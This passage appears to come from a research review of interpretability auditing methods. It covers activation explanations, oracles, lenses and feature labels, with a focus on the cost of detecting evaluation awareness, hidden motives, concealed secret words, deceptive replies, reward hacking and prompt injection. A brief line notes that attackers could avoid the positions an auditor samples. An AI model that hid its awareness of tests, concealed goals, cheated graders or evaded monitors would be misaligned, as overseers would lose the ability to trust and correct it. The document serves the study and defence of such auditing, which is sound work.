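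If the judge made mistakes at the same rate everywhere, false alarms could not explain these results. The figure of under 1 percent for ordinary use would put that rate below 0.02 percent per explanation, far too low to produce 26 percent. But ordinary conversations rarely look like exams, and the judge may make more mistakes on those that do. A harder comparison used 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The method flagged two of them, or 4 percent, and both were about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat 4 percent as an approximate noise floor and note that 10 of their 16 evaluations exceeded 5 percent. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

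With a sample of only 50, the 95 percent confidence interval for two out of 50 runs from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so a rate of 6 or 7 percent on an evaluation may be noise. The 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified is well above that range, and the 16 percent on destructive coding is only just above it.

The judge's 97 percent agreement with human graders doesn't establish its false-alarm rate either. Most of the disagreements must have been misses or borderline cases, because the one-hit rule flagged fewer than 1 percent of ordinary transcripts. If the disagreements had all been false alarms and ordinary transcripts had the same error rate, the rule would have flagged 78 percent of those transcripts. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent would require grading about 3,000 explanations from transcripts without the behavior and finding no false alarms.

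Better support comes from experiments that changed how much a transcript should look like a test. In one experiment, adding a vector associated with evaluation awareness to the model's activations raised the measured rate on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several differences were within noise. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts these results as evidence that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment.

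The percentages are still useful only for comparisons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the threshold of one hit out of 50 arbitrary, and say that the results do not show how strongly the model believes it is in a test. A result of about 26 percent could also arise either because a quarter of transcripts are full of references to a test or because every transcript has them at 0.6 percent of positions. Reporting how many of the 50 explanations were hits in each transcript would distinguish these cases without requiring any more explanations.

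The sampling formula also helps explain why the method missed suspicions that the model stated openly in the blackmail test. If the passage with the suspicion took up 40 tokens of a 4,000-token response, $p$ would be 0.01, and 50 random tokens would have only a 39 percent chance of including any of it. More samples might not have helped, because even the explanations at tokens next to the passage did not mention a test. An auditor should therefore have a language model read the transcript before explaining any activations, which costs very little and finds whatever the model wrote openly.

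### Fixed positions

Other researchers have chosen positions by convention. According to Torrielli and colleagues, a study of whether explanations reveal a model's unspoken reasoning on math problems used only the last position before the answer. This makes sense for short problems, since the model is about to answer and the activation there can include information from the whole problem. It also requires only one explanation per problem. However, it misses any intermediate step the model worked out at an earlier position if the last activation no longer reflects it.

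Bowkis and Africa (2026), in *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs*, gave transcripts of AI agents to a second model, the monitor, and examined its activations at eight evenly spaced positions. They were looking for signs that the monitor had detected reward hacking, which is when an agent satisfies the grader without properly doing the task. With even spacing, a passage is sure to contain one of the positions only if it is longer than the gap between them. In a 10,000-token transcript the gap is 1,250 tokens, so a 100-token passage has an 8 percent chance of containing a position, about the same as with random picks.

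Most of these positions gave explanations of the local format, such as command-line output. On one task, the explanations for a run that cheated and a run that didn't were nearly identical. Choosing positions that received more of the monitor's attention did not help. Bowkis and Africa also created a new position by asking the monitor whether the agent had cheated, then explained the activation at its yes-or-no answer. This was at least as informative as the eight evenly spaced positions. The method suits an auditor who wants to know what a monitor can infer, but it is less suitable for finding out what a model was representing earlier, since the question itself may prompt the conclusion.

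Another convention is to explain activations at the chat template's tokens, which separate the turns of a conversation. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* compared activations from a full prompt with those from only the markers that open the assistant's turn, where the model has processed the user's message but has not started its reply. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent audit a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive, the explanations that revealed the motive appeared most often at the assistant marker. The rabbit in the carrot couplet likewise appeared at the line break. Separators seem to be good places to look, but we can't tell from a few successful cases how much better they are than other positions.

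### Ranking positions before explaining them

Torrielli and colleagues explained and judged every position in their transcripts, which came from four datasets. This let them check how well an auditor would have done with any smaller selection of positions.

Two datasets concern prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the model in text it is supposed to process. OpenPromptInjection contains attacks at known places in the text, and Tensor Trust contains attacks written by players of an online game. Liars' Bench contains honest and deceptive replies. The fourth dataset comes from the models fine-tuned to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". All four models with released NLAs (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B) appear in every dataset except Liars' Bench, which covers only Gemma-3-27B and Llama, so there are 14 combinations of model and dataset. Tensor Trust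 and Liars' Bench account for about nine tenths of the 4,705,657 explanations, and the secret-word dataset accounts for only 26,684.

The share of explanations that were on-task was 1 to 2 percent on Liars' Bench, 13 to 25 percent on OpenPromptInjection, 16 to 30 percent on the secret words, and 68 to 86 percent on Tensor Trust. In OpenPromptInjection, on-task explanations were 13 to 66 times as common inside the injected text as in the rest of the user's message.

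The researchers then looked for a quick way to predict which positions would be on-task. They computed thirteen signals from a single forward pass of the target model, in three groups:

- Four describe the model's next-token predictions, such as the surprisal of a token, $-\log p_t(x_t)$, which is high if the model considered that token unlikely.
- Four describe attention, such as how much of it goes to the first few tokens and how much the model's attention heads differ from each other.
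- Five describe the activation vector, such as its length, how far it moved since the previous position, and how much of it a few large entries account for.

A signal's AUROC is the probability that a random on-task position scores higher on it than a random off-task one. A useless signal has an AUROC of 0.5, and one below 0.5 becomes useful if its sign is reversed. After these reversals, the median was 0.584 and the best was 0.796. The best signal came from the activation vector in 11 of the 14 combinations, from attention in three, and never from the next-token predictions.

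Whether an auditor should explain positions where the model is certain about the next token or positions where it is uncertain depends on the threat, and an auditor who chooses wrongly will do worse than random. Injected instructions are fluent text, so on-task positions tended to be those where the model was fairly certain. A model that is withholding a word is uncertain where the word would go, so the relation reversed in that case.

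Combining signals helped. Torrielli and colleagues converted each signal to a rank between 0 and 1 and averaged every possible pair with three sets of weights:

$$e = \alpha\, r_1 + (1-\alpha)\, r_2, \qquad \alpha \in \{0.25, 0.5, 0.75\}$$

Thirteen signals form 78 pairs, which gave 234 combinations in addition to the single signals. On transcripts not used for selection, the best pair beat the best single signal in all 14 cases, by 0.005 to 0.194.

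A signal can have a respectable AUROC and still rank an off-task position first. In seven of the ten combinations where on-task positions were rare or fairly rare, the best single signal's top-ranked position was off-task in every transcript. In several cases it was the first token of the transcript, where activations are unusually large regardless of the text. One bad position barely changes an average over thousands, but an auditor who can generate only one explanation would get an explanation of that position alone.

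### A ranker that uses only chat structure

The simplest method did best. Torrielli and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features to a probability, on four features available from the formatted transcript: the token's position, the transcript's length, whether the text comes from the system message, the user or the assistant, and whether the token belongs to the input, the reply, or the template markers between them. The method doesn't use the words themselves or require running the target model.

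This ranker had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations. We can also compare methods by the share of their choices that were on-task, with eight explanations per transcript. Averaged over the ten combinations with on-task shares of 30 percent or less, this was 49 percent for the ranker, 39 percent for the best pair of signals, and 19 percent for random choice. By the sampling formula, going from 19 to 49 percent reduces the explanations needed for a 95 percent chance of a hit from 15 to 5. The estimate of 5 is somewhat optimistic because the ranker often picks neighboring positions.

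The main result is the audit success rate with a budget of 5 percent of positions, which the table gives as a fraction of the rate from explaining every position. An audit of a transcript succeeds if it produces at least one on-task explanation, or at least three under a stricter rule.

| Dataset | Random choice, one hit | Chat structure, one hit | Chat structure, three hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 0.761 | 0.995 | 0.785 |
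| Secret words | 0.594 | 0.958 | 0.568 |
| Tensor Trust | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

On Liars' Bench, chat structure reached 0.813 when one hit was required. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the lower score to deception being spread over a conversation, because whether a reply is a lie depends on the system message, the earlier turns and the final answer.

Random choice performs about as well as the sampling formula predicts. OpenPromptInjection transcripts average about 140 positions, so explaining 5 percent of them means seven explanations. With an average on-task share of 18 percent, the formula gives 0.76. On Tensor Trust, most positions are on-task, so any selection works as well as the ranker's.

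The drop when three hits are required occurs because the secret-word transcripts average only 70 positions. Explaining 5 percent of them gives three or four explanations, so nearly all would have to be hits. The stricter rule might do much better in long transcripts, where the same percentage gives hundreds of explanations.

The location of the best positions can matter as much as their number. In three datasets, the best pairs of signals ranked the markers that precede the reply higher than the input for most models. A developer can explain the activations at these markers before the model starts writing, in time to stop a harmful reply. In the secret-word experiment with Llama, the explanations included the hidden word at 21 percent of positions in the user's message and 15 percent of positions in the model's reply, so waiting for the reply would have made the word harder to find.

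### How far the result carries

Each label used to train the ranker requires generating an explanation. For each combination, Torrielli and colleagues trained on four fifths of the transcripts and tested on the rest. Training on OpenPromptInjection with Qwen took about 89,000 labeled explanations, or 11.6 million generated tokens at the average length. The secret-word rankers needed only about 5,300 each, so a smaller set can be enough when the transcripts are alike. An auditor with a dozen transcripts would do better to use the whole budget to explain them instead of training a ranker.

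Choosing positions is also easier on these datasets than in a real audit, because each dataset puts the threat in a fairly fixed part of the conversation, and Torrielli and colleagues tested each ranker on transcripts from the dataset it was trained on. A ranker that has learned where OpenPromptInjection puts its attacks may be of little use against an attacker who hides instructions elsewhere. Attackers who know which positions an auditor explains have good reason to avoid those positions.

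It is also unclear how many explanations an auditor would need for a longer transcript. The median transcript lengths in the study were between 74 and 264 positions, so the 5 percent budget allowed about 4 to 13 explanations. In a 10,000-token agent transcript, it would allow 500. An auditor might still need only 4 to 13 there, or might need far more than 500 if the evidence takes up a few tokens in the middle of a tool's output. The study doesn't show which, and Torrielli and colleagues list longer agent transcripts as untested.

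All the labels came from one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without human review. It saw only the explanation and a yes-or-no question, so it judged whether the explanation was relevant, not whether it was true. On the secret-word dataset the difference is small, because 88 to 93 percent of the on-task explanations contain the actual word. On the other datasets it is considerable:

- In OpenPromptInjection, 28 to 47 percent of the explanations in the system message were on-task, compared with 22 to 34 percent inside the injected text. The system message contains the model's legitimate task and no attack, but an explanation of that task can satisfy the judge's question about embedded instructions.
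- In Tensor Trust, the model has instructions to protect an access code. Explanations of a model that is simply obeying them also counted as on-task.
- In Liars' Bench with Llama, 67.5 percent of on-task positions were in a system message, and most of these belonged to transcripts in which the system message tells the model to lie. Anybody could discover that by reading the message.

A ranker trained on these labels would learn to favor the system message, where it can score hits without finding any attack. The 0.995 on OpenPromptInjection is therefore a good measure of how well chat structure predicts the judge's answers, but it probably overstates how well chat structure locates injections. The success measure also doesn't count false alarms.

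A stricter definition of on-task would also change the numbers drastically. Only 5 to 181 of the roughly 110,000 positions per model had explanations that explicitly described an injected or overriding instruction, although nearly all of these were in the right place. For the model with 181, that is 0.17 percent of positions, and most of its 800 transcripts contained no such explanation for a selection method to find.

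The more modest finding, that some positions yield much more useful explanations than others, is better supported. A token's place in the conversation predicts much of the difference. Selecting positions by place can therefore improve on random choice for threats that appear in regular places, as long as somebody checks what the selected explanations are about.

### Setting a budget

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 agent transcripts of 2,000 positions each and wants to find the ones in which the model recognized a test. Explaining every position at 130 tokens each would take 260 million tokens. A small pilot can reduce this total considerably.

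1. **Take a pilot sample.** The auditor explains ten random positions in each of 40 transcripts, which takes 52,000 tokens, and has the judge label the results. A person reads all the on-task explanations and some of the others to check that the judge's question picks out the right thing. Running the same pilot on transcripts that can't contain the behavior gives a first estimate of the false-alarm rate.

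2. **Estimate $p$, and look at how the hits are distributed.** Twelve hits out of 400 give an estimate of 3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.5 to 5 percent if the hits are independent. If they are spread evenly over the transcripts, the auditor needs about 99 explanations per transcript. If all twelve come from three transcripts, the share is about 40 percent in those three and possibly zero in the rest, so six explanations per transcript would be enough to find others like them. A pilot without any hits would only show that the average share is probably below 0.75 percent.

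3. **Choose a selector.** Random sampling is fine if the share is above a half, or if the auditor doesn't know what form the behavior takes. A ranker is worth considering if the share is low and the transcripts have the same format. With too few transcripts to train one, the auditor can favor the markers before each reply and the end of the input, which Torrielli and colleagues recommend. Some of the budget should go to random positions in any case, because a selector that always skips the middle of a transcript will never reveal what is there.

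4. **Set the number of explanations and the number of hits required.** With evenly spread hits, 99 random explanations in each of the 1,000 transcripts take 12.9 million tokens. If a ranker raised the on-task share as much as it did in the study, by a factor of about 2.6, then 38 explanations would be enough, or 4.9 million tokens. Explaining 80 whole transcripts to train it would take another 20.8 million and wipe out the saving. Labeling 5,300 random positions instead would take only 0.7 million, though nobody has shown that a ranker trained this way works on long transcripts. The auditor then chooses how many hits to require, using the false-alarm rate from the pilot, and raises the budget if the stricter rule would miss too many real cases.

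## Making each explanation cheaper to produce

The audit of 1,000 transcripts required 99,000 explanations of 130 tokens each, or 12.9 million tokens in total. Once the auditor has chosen which positions to explain, the other way to reduce that total is to generate shorter explanations. The options range from a somewhat shorter paragraph to a single word, and each has a different drawback.

### Shorter explanations

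An NLA has little reason to be brief. Its training rewards whatever helps the reconstructor, and an unnecessary sentence costs nothing. To find out how much of the text was unnecessary, one researcher trained several NLAs for Qwen3-8B with a charge for every token:

$$r(h, z) = R(h, z) - \lambda\,|z|$$

Here $R$ is the usual reconstruction reward, $|z|$ is the number of tokens in the explanation, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. All the NLAs started from the same supervised checkpoint and went through 250 steps of reinforcement learning.

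With a penalty of 0.001, explanations were 28 percent shorter than without one and the FVE was 0.007 higher, a difference too small to mean much without repeated runs. With a penalty of 0.002, they were about 40 percent shorter and the FVE fell by 0.015. In both cases, explanations were still getting shorter when training stopped. A 40 percent cut would reduce the audit above from 12.9 million tokens to 7.7 million and would also shorten the judge's input. The researcher isn't sure how much of the reduction came from more concise wording and how much from leaving things out.

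In the original runs, the researcher meant to train the reconstructor alongside the verbalizer but mistakenly left it fixed during reinforcement learning. A fixed reconstructor can't adapt to terser text, so the mistake may have made shortening seem more harmful than it is. After correcting it, the researcher repeated the experiment for two of the penalties and got similar results. However, two models trained together may develop a shorthand that people can't read, and nobody has systematically checked the shortened explanations for this.

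### Why a stable FVE is not enough

FVE can stay stable even when explanations lose the content an auditor cares about, because it weights each piece of content by how much it changes the activation and averages over all activations. Suppose awareness of a test occurs in one activation out of 50 and accounts for 5 percent of the variance in those activations (both numbers are invented). A verbalizer that never mentioned it would lose only about 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 in FVE.

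The most recent tokens of the text strongly affect every activation. When the researcher raised the penalty to 0.03, most explanations shrank to a few words repeating the end of the input, and some were empty. The repeated words help the reconstructor, but the auditor can already see them in the transcript.

Very different explanations can also have the same FVE. In another experiment, a researcher trained an ordinary NLA and one whose explanations were initially attempts to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. After reinforcement learning, both reached an FVE of about 0.67, but their explanations were still quite different. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more extreme case with Qwen2.5-7B. An NLA first trained on implausible statements reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible.

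Testing the shorter explanations on the audit's own task is safer. If they are 40 percent shorter, the same budget produces 1.67 times as many, so the auditor gets more on-task explanations if the share that are on-task falls by less than 40 percent. Models that conceal a known word are convenient for this test. Detecting a drop in that share from 20 to 15 percent would take about 900 positions with each verbalizer, or around 190,000 generated tokens in total.

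### Putting the most important content first

Researchers have also proposed training a verbalizer to start with the most important content and add detail as it goes. The idea comes from Matryoshka SAEs, in which small dictionaries sit inside larger ones. In the simplest version, the reconstructor receives only the first $K$ tokens of each explanation, with $K$ chosen at random. But some activations take more words to describe than others, so a cutoff that ignores this could encourage unnaturally compressed text. A more flexible version would let the verbalizer place markers between levels of detail. Training would score the reconstruction at each marker and penalize the number of tokens since the previous one.

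An auditor could then generate 20 tokens at every position and continue only where those tokens looked interesting. If one position in ten did, the average would be 31 tokens per position instead of 130. But "important" here means important for reconstruction, so signs of test awareness might come last, and the auditor could miss them by stopping early.

The open NLAs already tend to discuss the wider context first and the final token last, so stopping them early requires no training. Much of the lost text describes a token the auditor can see, but some of it could be predictions about what comes next. For the carrot verse, the last paragraph of the explanation suggested several possible endings beyond those in earlier paragraphs.

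### Cheaper training for question answering

Auditors who already have specific questions can use an activation oracle, whose answers may be only a sentence long. An oracle doesn't need the reinforcement learning that makes NLAs so expensive to train, although it works better if it is trained to read activations before it is trained to answer questions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared two kinds of initial training for oracles that read activations from Claude Opus 4.6. Some oracles started from one of four checkpoints saved during NLA training, and others from models trained on PastLens, the simpler task of reproducing the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation. PastLens takes little compute because the correct output is already in the text, so the model can process it in one pass instead of generating it token by token. They trained the PastLens models on between 16,000 and 3 million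 sequences, then gave all the oracles the same supervised training on questions and answers.

Every oracle that started from an NLA did better than one with no practice. More reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, and the checkpoint from before it began sometimes beat the later ones. The PastLens oracles often did about as well as those that started from an NLA, despite their cheaper training. On a test of whether a hint had influenced the model's answer, some of them went back to reproducing text, apparently because the question training had failed to override their earlier training. This failure is easy to notice because the output doesn't answer the question.

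Small differences between the oracles' scores don't mean much, because rewording a question could shift a score by 10 percent in either direction. Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that starting from an NLA is not currently the most practical way to build a strong oracle.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce vague and invented answers by training on text the target model had generated, improving the conversational data, supplying activations from more layers, and changing the formula for inserting them. They report marginal gains in capability but substantial gains in ease of use.

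Open-ended questions are still difficult for activation oracles. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave an oracle activations from a model working on a logic puzzle with missing information, and the oracle could not identify what the model was confused about. It also could not reliably tell whether a model had changed its answer to please the user when the model's written reasoning didn't mention the user. The oracle did better when it could choose from several plausible answers.

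### Scoring a list of answers

If the auditor can list the possible answers, the oracle doesn't have to write anything. Suppose the question about the carrot verse is which word the next line will end on, and the candidates are "rabbit", "habit" and "mouse". The auditor inserts the activation and the question as usual, places each candidate after them in turn, and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens:

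$$s(c) = \sum_t \log p(c_t \mid c_{<t}, q, h), \qquad P(c) = \frac{e^{s(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s(c')}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $h$ is the activation and $c$ is a candidate. The candidate with the highest score is the answer, and $P(c)$ is the oracle's confidence in it. Candidates should have similar lengths, because every additional token lowers the score.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared this with four other ways of measuring an oracle's confidence:

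- the probability the oracle assigned to the answer it wrote
- how often the most common answer came up in 20 samples
- a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote when asked how confident it was
- the probabilities it gave to five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high"

The experiment used models that each conceal one of 20 words. Combining the 20 words with 100 prompts for the concealing model and three questions for the oracle gave 6,000 samples for each method with each of four oracles. An oracle without access to the activations could have guessed the word only one time in 20.

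In the table, AUROC measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Oracle for | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, scored list | AUROC, written number | AUROC, 20 samples | AUROC, scored list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
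| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The scored list was more accurate than the written answers for every oracle. Almost all the wrong written answers named none of the 20 words and were instead words like "secret", "password" or "yes", or were blank. In a third to a half of these cases, the scored list gave the right word. Torrielli and colleagues explain that generic words take probability away from the secret word when the oracle writes freely, and a list prevents this by excluding them. The activations therefore held information that the oracle could use but didn't write down.

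Confidence is well calibrated if answers with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. To measure this, Torrielli and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. The error was 0.08 to 0.13 for the scored list and 0.56 to 0.78 for the written number. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, although it was right only 22 percent of the time. Auditors should ignore such numbers.

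Without a list, agreement between 20 sampled answers is a better guide, with an error of 0.06 to 0.18 at the standard sampling temperature. Ten answers gave most of the benefit. An auditor with enough labeled examples can instead rescale the probability of a single written answer, which worked about as well.

Scoring a list takes very little computation because the oracle only has to read it. The prompt and 20 one- or two-word candidates might total 90 tokens. In this study, each prompt also contained activations from ten positions. Explaining those positions with an NLA would mean generating 1,300 tokens, or 130 per position, though it would give ten separate descriptions instead of one answer. The oracle's accuracy still depends heavily on the choice of layer. For Qwen3.6-27B, it was 6 percent with activations from halfway through the model and 41 percent with those from three quarters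 of the way through.

### What a fixed list misses

The candidates' probabilities always add up to 1, so one candidate can rank first even if the right answer isn't on the list. In the study, the list always included the secret word. An auditor looking for a hidden objective usually doesn't know what to list, and Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest and most important case. They suggest having the oracle write its own answers, ranking them by probability or by agreement between samples, and checking the highest-ranked ones by hand.

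The pilot used to set the budget can supply some of the candidates. The auditor could collect the themes that come up in the pilot's 400 NLA explanations and score them on all the other activations. Running the same list on a model known not to have the behavior would show how high the oracle's confidence gets when every candidate is wrong. The list would still leave out anything that didn't come up in the pilot.

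A low score for a candidate is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. When the oracles wrote their answers, accuracy varied widely between secret words. The oracle for Qwen3-8B found "moon" 83 percent of the time and "rock" 12 percent.

### Reading out words with a lens

A lens converts an activation into a ranked list of words without a question or a generated description. The oldest is the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to an activation from an earlier layer:

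$$\text{softmax}(W_U\, N(h))$$

Here $N$ is the model's final normalization, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result shows what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. This works poorly when the remaining layers would have changed the activation a lot.

The J-lens, which appeared in 2026, tries to account for those layers. It multiplies the activation by a matrix $J_\ell$ before the last step. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, define this matrix as

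$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The matrix records how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ affects the final vectors at the same and later positions, averaged over many texts. The words at the top of the list are therefore ones the model is inclined to produce at some point, not necessarily next. The R-lens calculates the matrix differently and works better in early layers. Once the matrix is fitted, reading a Llama-3.3-70B activation takes about 2 billion operations, roughly 8,000 times fewer than writing a 130-token explanation.

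The output is limited to single tokens. When Llama-3.1-8B read a description of an object whose gravity traps light, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, which could equally suggest black coffee. Gong and colleagues compare three ways to get whole phrases:

- **Template Lens** compares the activation with a list of concepts prepared in advance.
- **Oracle Lens** trains a model to write phrases that describe the activation. In the released *oracle-lens-ao-checkpoints*, the training task is to turn a reconstructed activation back into the text it came from.
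- **Concept Lens**, their own method, takes likely first words from a J-lens or R-lens and has the original model complete them. It then puts each phrase into a fixed prompt, records the activations that result, and ranks the phrases by how well these match the activation under study.

Concept Lens is a form of candidate scoring in which the model writes the list of candidates. Gong and colleagues tested it on five models, using 2,400 sentences per model that describe a concept without naming it. Averaged over the models, Concept Lens ranked the right concept in the top ten in 36.6 percent of cases with the J-lens and 54.5 percent with the R-lens. Template Lens reached 21.7 percent, largely because its list of 38,400 concepts contained only a quarter of the answers. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten 80 to 99 percent of the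 time, so its main weakness is generating the right phrase.

These numbers come from a lenient test of all three lenses, because a concept counted if it reached the top ten at any of 26 to 52 layers. An auditor who doesn't know the answer could have to look through several hundred entries. The model also has the original text when it proposes phrases, so a plausible candidate may come from the text alone. However, the scoring does depend on the activation. In one example, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd when a phrase was sarcastic and 4,930th when the same phrase was sincere.

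The most direct comparison with generated text is inconclusive. Gong and colleagues gave Concept Lens and Oracle Lens the same activations from one layer of Qwen3.6-27B and allowed each ten outputs. The right concept appeared in 1.1 percent of cases with the J-lens, 2.8 percent with the R-lens and 2.2 percent with Oracle Lens. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. The layer was also a poor choice, because concepts become much easier to read a few layers later.

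The difference in preparation compute is clearer. For Qwen3.6-27B, calibrating Concept Lens for 52 layers took at most 0.1 A100-hours, not counting the underlying lens. Gong and colleagues estimate that training Oracle Lens for one layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 A100-hours. Each Oracle Lens query then takes about five seconds, while Concept Lens reads all 52 layers in just over four.

Even a correct phrase leaves out how ideas relate. "Deception" could mean that the model is deceiving someone, suspects the user of lying, or is reading a spy novel. A full explanation can at least include a claim about which of these applies, and the auditor can then check it.

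| Method | Cost | Openness to unexpected findings | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLA with a mild length penalty | High, but moderately below a normal NLA | High | May omit content that matters little for reconstruction |
| Oracle with written answers | Low per answer, and training needs no reinforcement learning | Limited by the question | Vague or invented answers that change with the wording |
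| Oracle with a scored list | Very low per answer | None beyond the list | Picks an answer even if the right one is missing |
| Logit lens, J-lens or R-lens | Lowest per activation | High, but only for single tokens | Returns fragments of concepts |
| Template Lens | Low per query, after preparing a large list | None beyond the list | Misses every concept not on the list |
| Concept Lens | Seconds per query for all layers, with little preparation | Fairly high for short phrases | Often fails to propose the right phrase |
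| Oracle Lens | Seconds per query for one layer, after very expensive training | Fairly high for short phrases | Rarely named the right concept in the single-layer test |

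## Labelling features once instead of explaining every activation

Every method in the table above requires some work for each activation it reads. With feature labels, most of that work is done in advance. A researcher can label each feature in an SAE's dictionary once, store the labels, and look them up wherever the features are active, without generating any tokens.

For example, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and their labels, labels feature 118,443 in a dictionary for layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B "detailed classifications and descriptions of species and systems". The entry lists GPT-4o-mini as the label's author.

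To read a transcript this way, an auditor runs the target model over it, applies the SAE to the activations, and notes which features are active at each position. In the dictionaries studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), several dozen features can be active at once, so 10,000 positions can produce several hundred thousand labels. Nobody has to read them all, because a judge model can go through the dictionary once and mark the features whose labels concern, say, being tested. The auditor then only has to check where those features are active, so judging, like labelling, is done once per dictionary.

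### When a labeled dictionary pays for itself

Labeling a dictionary costs the same however little anybody uses it, while explanations cost nothing until somebody generates them. The two approaches cost the same when

$$F\,(w + s) = N\,T\,c$$

where $F$ is the number of features, $w$ the cost of writing a label, $s$ the cost of scoring it, and $N$ the number of activations to explain. As before, $T$ is the number of tokens in an explanation and $c$ the price of generating one.

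Suppose the dictionary has 131,072 features, like the one in the Neuronpedia example. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found that writing a label takes about 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens. Paulo and colleagues report that scoring a label on 100 short texts takes 17,000 input tokens and 240 output tokens. At the 27B prices in *Mid-Harness* ($0.30 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens), writing a label costs $0.00035 and scoring it costs $0.0056. A 130-token NLA explanation costs $0.00026.

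| | Cost of the dictionary | Break-even with 130-token explanations | Break-even with 500-token explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | $46 | 176,000 activations | 46,000 activations |
| Labels and scores | $777 | 3.0 million activations | 777,000 activations |

With 130-token explanations, labelling features once becomes cheaper than explaining every activation after about 18 transcripts of 10,000 positions each, or about 300 if the labels are scored. The 1,000-transcript audit in the budgeting example explained only a sample of activations, which took 99,000 explanations and cost $26. For that audit alone, explaining the sampled activations directly would be cheaper than labelling a dictionary of features.

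Labels make more sense for covering every position, or when many people will use the same dictionary. They also suit training runs, where NLAs are too slow. The calculation leaves out training the SAE, which people don't need to do if they download one. It also assumes that a label is as useful as an explanation, which often overrates labels.

### How the standard pipeline writes and scores a label

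The usual procedure comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They worked at OpenAI and used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. A neuron is one of the individual units in a model's MLP layers. Researchers have since applied the same steps to SAE features:

1. Run the target model over a large collection of text, and save the excerpts in which the feature is most active.
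2. Show these excerpts to a second model, the explainer, with the activations marked, and ask it for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description and some new text to another model, the simulator, and have it predict how active the feature will be at each token.

The simulator predicts a whole number $k$ from 0 to 10. Its probabilities for the eleven numbers give an expected activation at token $t$, and the score is the correlation between these expectations and the real activations:

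$$\hat{a}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\, p(k \mid \text{label}, \text{text}, t), \qquad \text{score} = \text{corr}(a, \hat{a})$$

A score of 1 would mean that the label is enough to predict exactly where the feature is active and its relative strength in each place. Most of the neuron labels scored far lower. According to *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons*, only about 5,203 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or 1.7 percent, had scores above 0.7. One reason is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short label can describe well. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features score significantly higher than neurons.

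The first step, collecting examples, can miss some features. Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text, in pieces of 256 tokens. With 131,000 SAE features per layer, an average of 15 percent were never active, and 30 percent were active no more than 200 times. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5 percent were never active. An auditor who cares about long agent transcripts should therefore collect examples from similar transcripts, or the most relevant features may end up without a label.

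The third step was by far the most expensive. The simulator's prompt listed each token separately, with a separator and a placeholder for its activation, so it was much longer than the text itself. In the simplest version, the simulator wrote its predictions one at a time. Scoring one feature on 100 excerpts this way takes 497,000 input tokens and 47,000 output tokens.

Bills and colleagues also devised a version that gets all the predictions for an excerpt in a single forward pass, which reduces the input to 105,000 tokens and nearly eliminates the output. But it needs the simulator's probabilities for tokens in the prompt, which providers of the best closed models don't supply. The simulator also had to be large, because it had to learn an unusual task from its prompt alone.

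### Detection, fuzzing and other cheaper scores

EleutherAI simplified the problem by asking whether a feature is active instead of exactly how active it is. The first question matters more because SAE features are inactive on nearly all text. A good label should let a reader sort texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't.

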